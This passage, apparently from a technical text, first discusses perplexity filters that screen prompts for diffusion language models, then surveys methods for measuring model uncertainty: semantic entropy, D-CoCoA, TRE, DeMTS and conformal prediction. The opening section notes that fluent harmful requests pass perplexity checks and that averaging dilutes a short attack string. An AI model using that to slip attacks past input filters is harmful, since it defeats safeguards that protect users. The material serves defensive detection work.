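Text avoids the problem of stretched coordinates because token probabilities have no units, but the other problems also occur in text. Like a picture of a single colour, a prompt that repeats one word a thousand times is easy to predict. Its perplexity is very low, so a two-sided test would catch it, but a one-sided test for high perplexity would not. Perplexity measures how unusual the wording is rather than whether the intent is harmful, so a harmful request in fluent English passes either test, while computer code, misspellings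 or a language that is rare in the training data can set off false alarms.

For a diffusion language model, the simplest replacement is to have a small autoregressive model score the prompt. A separate model can do this because the check only tests whether the prompt resembles ordinary text. Models that can also run autoregressively, such as DiffusionGemma, can do the scoring themselves. Their autoregressive mode is a different policy from the one users encounter, which would matter for a KL penalty but not here, since neither mode wrote the prompt. A separate checker can, however, miss a prompt that is unfamiliar to the main model but easy for the checker to predict.

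A masked diffusion language model can also score a prompt with the ELBO. Noise in that score is a bigger concern than a constant error, which would do no harm because the check only compares the score with a threshold. If each random draw masks a single token of the 220-token prompt above, 91% of draws miss the attack string and give a perplexity of about 20, while the other 9% give about 10,000. The developer has to average many draws, and the average again dilutes a short attack in a long prompt.

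Masking each short stretch in turn and predicting it from the text on both sides avoids this dilution and shows where the strange tokens are. With windows of 20 tokens, the example takes 11 network runs. The resulting probabilities do not multiply to the likelihood of the prompt, because each prediction uses tokens on both sides, but an alarm can work without that likelihood. A threshold taken from an autoregressive model's perplexities would not work for these scores, so the alarm needs its own, which the developer can set by scoring many ordinary prompts in the same way.

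## How can a model's uncertainty be measured without sequence probabilities?

The simplest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This works for every kind of model, but it multiplies the computation needed for each reply and misses mistakes that the model makes every time. With a diffusion language model, developers can also get useful information about uncertainty from a single reply by recording how the network's predictions changed as the reply was generated.

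### Wording, facts and calibration

A model can be certain that Paris is the capital of France and still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) contrast this with a model that was asked for the target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes answered KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D (incorrect). They call wrong answers that depend on chance *confabulations*, and distinguish them from errors a model repeats consistently, such as common misconceptions in its training data.

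An uncertainty score can rank answers correctly without being *calibrated*. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right. Suppose it answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers:

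$$0.6 \times |0.9 - 0.8| + 0.4 \times |0.6 - 0.65| = 0.08$$

Halving every confidence raises this error to 0.35 but leaves the ranking unchanged. A good ranking is enough to pick out the most doubtful answers for a human reviewer, but estimating how often the remaining answers are wrong also requires calibration.

### Semantic entropy from probabilities and from counts

For an autoregressive model, the uncertainty measures that take the least compute are the likelihood of the reply and the average *token entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over candidates for the next token. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 nats. Both measures mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts.

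*Semantic entropy* separates the two by grouping sampled answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second model judges. If $p_c$ is the total probability of group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The standard version needs the log-likelihood of each sampled answer. The implementation in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, rescales the likelihoods to add up to one and sums them within each group. Suppose a model gives these five answers when asked which gas bleach and vinegar release:

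| Sampled answer | Meaning | Likelihood | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas. | Chlorine | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| It's chlorine. | Chlorine | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| They release chlorine. | Chlorine | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Chloramine. | Chloramine | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Chloramine gas. | Chloramine | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The groups have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.50. Without likelihoods, one can set the weights by counting answers. Three of the five answers are chlorine and two are chloramine, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy is 0.67. Treating all five wordings as different answers would give an entropy of 1.61.

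The main loss from counting is precision. If the model would name a second gas 10% of the time, five samples will all agree 59% of the time, making the estimate zero. The true entropy is 0.33, but the average estimate from five samples is 0.22. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) therefore estimates a range of plausible values for the semantic entropy instead of a single number. The method can use the meanings alone or add likelihoods where they are available.

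But weighting answers by their likelihoods can also give a wrong estimate. Suppose a model names one gas in a fixed phrase half of the time, and otherwise names another gas in one of a thousand equally likely sentences. The fixed phrase has a likelihood of 0.5 and each sentence has a likelihood of 0.0005, so the rescaled weights almost ignore the second gas and the estimated entropy is near zero. The true entropy is 0.69, and counting approaches it as the number of samples grows. Counting also works when a model reasons before it answers, because each sampled answer comes with its own chain of thought.

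Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten sampled answers per question. Its average AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one, was 0.790. Ordinary entropy over wordings reached 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.687. The counting version performed about as well as the standard one, and they also used it to check 150 claims in biographies that GPT-4 had written, when GPT-4's output probabilities were not available.

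Grouping answers by meaning can cause errors. In one test, a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the semantic entropy is zero with or without likelihoods, so the method misses the error.

### What the entropy of a denoising step measures

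At each step, a masked diffusion language model gives every candidate token a probability at each masked position, so the entropy at each position can be computed exactly. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Entropy*, use the average of these entropies as a measure of uncertainty. They prove that the sum of these entropies over all masked positions is at least the entropy of the missing text as a whole.

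For example, suppose the last two words of a reply are either "chlorine gas" or "carbon dioxide", with equal probability. Taken separately, each position has an entropy of 0.69, so the sum is 1.39, but the entropy over the two possible endings is only 0.69. Once the model has written "chlorine", the next word must be "gas", so the entropy at the second position is zero.

Counting each token's entropy only when the model places it therefore gives the right total, $0.69 + 0 = 0.69$. If the sampler fills both positions in one step, the total is 1.39, which is also right, because this sampler writes "chlorine dioxide" and "carbon gas" as often as the sensible endings. For a sampler that picks positions by a fixed rule and never edits tokens, the average of this total over many replies equals the entropy of the final text, though the total from a single reply is noisy. *The Information Dynamics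 of Generative Diffusion* (2025) makes a similar point about continuous diffusion, where the entropy can rise along one path while the average over all paths falls.

Another exact method uses random masks instead of the sampler's own steps. *Beam Search for Error-Correcting Codes via Conditional Diffusion* (2026) describes a conservation law under which the entropies at single positions, averaged over random masks and summed over all masking levels, equal the entropy of the whole sequence. In the two-word example, each position contributes $0.5 \times 0.69$ because the other word is hidden half the time on average, so the total is again 0.69.

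The detectors described next usually examine replies generated at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. If a fixed rule also determines the positions, the model writes the same reply every time, so the entropy of its output is zero. The entropies at each step can still be high, because they measure how uncertain the network's predictions were rather than how much the system's replies vary.

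### D-CoCoA and the signals behind it

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty measures on four diffusion language models and eight datasets, covering question answering, school mathematics, summaries and translation. Each measure was scored by its *prediction rejection ratio*, which shows how much the average quality of the remaining replies improves as the most uncertain replies are discarded, up to half of the total. Discarding replies at random scores 0, and discarding the worst replies first scores 1.

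A diffusion model has no next-token probabilities, so Vazhentsev and colleagues used the probabilities from the last denoising step to compute uncertainty measures designed for autoregressive models. These measures did badly. By the last step, the network's input includes nearly the whole reply, and even a wrong token can get a high probability given the other tokens. Methods that compare the meanings of several sampled replies, such as KLE, did much better on most models because they don't use these probabilities. However, generating the extra replies removes much of diffusion's speed advantage.

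They therefore looked for signals in the generation of a single reply:

- the ELBO, estimated from 16 random masks
- the average negative log-probability of each token at the step where the model placed it
- the average token entropy over all steps
- the number of network runs, and how often predictions changed along the way
- the average difference in meaning between the intermediate drafts and the final reply, where a draft consists of the most probable token at every position.

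D-CoCoA multiplies some of these signals together. The local version, D-CoCoA-L, multiplies the negative log-probability at placement by the difference between drafts and final text within each block. The global version, D-CoCoA-G, multiplies the negative ELBO per token by the number of network runs and by the difference over the whole reply. This ELBO estimate doesn't apply to DiffusionGemma, which has no mask token, so D-CoCoA-G uses the log-probability at placement there instead.

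The table shows averages over the eight datasets. CoCoA, the older method that D-CoCoA adapts, compares the reply with extra sampled replies instead of drafts.

| Measure | Extra replies? | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood from the last step | No | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Semantic entropy, last-step likelihoods | Yes | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
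| KLE | Yes | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| CoCoA with the ELBO | Yes | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.36 | – |
| Log-probability at placement | No | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Token entropy over all steps | No | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Drafts compared with final text | No | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| D-CoCoA-L | No | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| D-CoCoA-G | No | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

D-CoCoA-L adds about a hundredth as much running time as the best sampling methods. For a school mathematics problem, it takes 3.9 trillion extra operations, compared with 1,870 trillion for KLE. Vazhentsev and colleagues conclude that it is nearly as accurate as those methods, which is true for LLaDA, but on ReFusion it scores 0.31, compared with 0.39 for KLE. Developers who have the computing time to generate two extra replies can add them to D-CoCoA-L. This raised its score on LLaDA from 0.35 to 0.38.

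Much of D-CoCoA-L's accuracy comes from its first factor, the log-probability at placement. Adding the comparison between drafts raises the score by 0.08 on Dream, but by at most 0.02 on LLaDA and ReFusion, and slightly lowers it on DiffusionGemma. For a sampler with a fixed rule and no edits, summing the log-probability at placement over all tokens gives the exact log-likelihood that DUEL computes by replaying a text. When the model has just written the reply, no replay is needed because the network has already computed every term.

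Replacing the last-step likelihoods with the ELBO helped less reliably than the paper suggests. It raised semantic entropy's score from 0.19 to 0.27 on LLaDA and from 0.12 to 0.28 on ReFusion, but lowered it from 0.26 to 0.15 on Dream.

The theoretical argument for comparing drafts is also weak. Vazhentsev and colleagues prove that, for an ideal network, the average difference between drafts and final text cannot exceed the training loss. But the difference is at most 1 by definition, and the loss for a long reply is usually many nats, so the inequality would hold even if the drafts carried no information about errors.

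The average calibration error on LLaDA was 0.14 for the log-probability at placement, 0.15 for D-CoCoA-L and 0.26 for KLE. To compute these errors, the researchers rescaled each measure's scores so that the lowest in each test set became 0 and the highest became 1. A developer who wants actual probabilities would have to fit a conversion on answers already known to be right or wrong.

### TRE and DeMTS

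Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, add up the entropy of each token at the step where the model places it, and give later steps more weight:

$$\mathrm{TRE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T} \sum_{i \text{ placed at step } t} H_t(i)$$

Suppose a reply takes four steps and the tokens placed have entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, in that order. The score is about 2.2. If the model had placed the most uncertain token first and kept the others in the same order, the score would be about 0.8. Later steps get more weight because the researchers observed that wrong names and facts often appear near the end of generation, with a sharp rise in entropy.

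TRE needs no training and only one reply. *DeMTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector on labelled replies. The detector takes the full grid of entropies, with one row per token position and one column per step. Because the same position can hold a name in one reply and a comma in another, it first learns to sort the tokens into a few groups with more consistent roles. It then models how the groups influence each other and how their uncertainty changes.

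The table gives average AUROCs on TriviaQA (factual questions), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and CommonsenseQA, each with two generation settings. EigenScore measures how much a model's internal activations vary across several sampled replies. TraceDet and DynHD are earlier detectors trained for use on diffusion models.

| Detector | Needs labelled replies? | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
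|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.559 | 0.628 |
| EigenScore | No | 0.632 | 0.698 |
| TraceDet | Yes | 0.720 | 0.808 |
| DynHD | Yes | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| TRE | No | 0.827 | 0.811 |
| DeMTS | Yes | 0.873 | 0.874 |

DeMTS's lead over TRE is uncertain. Weng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to decide which replies were wrong, while Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B. Yet the detectors that appear in both papers have exactly the same scores, so at least some of these scores probably come from earlier work that used other labels.

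DeMTS also loses much of its accuracy on unfamiliar questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, its average AUROC fell to 0.735, compared with 0.729 for DynHD. TRE is therefore the safer choice for a developer who has no labelled replies from the intended use.

For TRE, choosing the right tokens matters far more than how the steps are weighted. On LLaDA, averaging the late entropies of all tokens lowered the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.822 to 0.640, while giving all steps equal weight lowered it only to 0.811. Because TRE is a sum, long replies tend to get higher scores than short ones, so a threshold set on one-line answers may flag too many paragraph-length replies. Weng and colleagues also warn that TRE is less effective when the model is confidently wrong.

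### Dependence on the model, the filling-in rule and the task

Of these three factors, the task has the clearest effect. D-CoCoA-L scored between 0.51 and 0.65 on TriviaQA across all four models. On the two summary datasets, both versions of D-CoCoA scored between 0.04 and 0.27 across all four models. On school mathematics with DiffusionGemma, D-CoCoA-L scored 0.03, barely better than discarding replies at random. Comparing drafts usually doesn't help with multiple-choice questions, because a one-token answer has no earlier drafts. TRE and DeMTS have so far been tested only on question answering.

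The best measure can depend on the model. Token entropy averaged over all steps performs better than both versions of D-CoCoA on ReFusion and DiffusionGemma, but worse than both on LLaDA and Dream. The trained detectors TraceDet and DynHD scored between 0.26 and 0.42 in Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, about the same as the log-probability at placement, which needs no training.

The evidence on filling-in rules is thinner. Weng and colleagues found that TRE's average accuracy stayed high with four different rules. Vazhentsev and colleagues used the same fast rule for three of their models and DiffusionGemma's own procedure for the fourth, so their results cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the model. A new rule can shift all the scores even if it leaves the ranking unchanged. Chen and colleagues point out that average entropy varies with the rule, so developers should set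 a new threshold whenever they change the rule.

### Conformal prediction from samples

Conformal prediction, which also sets the alarm thresholds for robots, can turn any of these scores into a guarantee. For questions with a known answer, it produces a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A version based on counts works as follows:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers, and sample 20 replies from the model to each.
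2. Score each question by the share of replies that do not have the correct meaning.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new question, sample 20 replies and keep every meaning that at least 20% of them express.

By the same ranking argument as for the robots' alarms, a new question from the same source has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold. When it does, the set contains the right answer. If 60% of the replies are chlorine and 40% are chloramine, the set contains both, so the user can see that the model is unsure.

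The guarantee does not require likelihoods or an accurate score; a poor score only makes the sets larger. *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) develops such a method for models that return only text, and reports that it mostly outperformed methods that use token-level outputs. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), such methods compare answers by meaning, so the guarantee covers an equivalent answer rather than an exact wording.

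The method is still not useful if the model never produces the right answer to ten or more of the 99 questions, because the threshold then rises to 1 and the set would have to include every possible answer. The 90% is also an average, so a method that covers 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones meets the target if nine in ten questions are easy.

The guarantee also depends on future questions resembling the calibration questions. If hard questions become more common, coverage falls. If half of the calibration questions were hard but 80% of new ones are, one can correct for this by giving each hard calibration question a weight of $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ and each easy one $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. These weights are likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a question is in the new and old data. They don't require the model's output probabilities, but someone still has to know or estimate them.

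*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the ratios by training a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, using numerical summaries of their meaning. Errors in the ratios weaken the guarantee, as in off-policy evaluation, and no weighting can help with a kind of question missing from the old data.

Large ratios also make the result less certain, because a few calibration questions then have a large effect on it. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one group of cases has a ratio of 21 and all others have a ratio of about 0.99, which corresponds to the group growing from 0.05% of the data to about 1%. Under older bounds, the calibration set counts as if it were 21 times smaller. The paper proves a less pessimistic bound that depends on the chi-squared divergence, which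 is about 0.2 here, and on the average ratio among the cases with the largest ratios.

A change to the model is easier to handle than a change in the questions. Developers can run the updated model on the old calibration questions, score its new replies and set a new threshold without computing a ratio between the two models.
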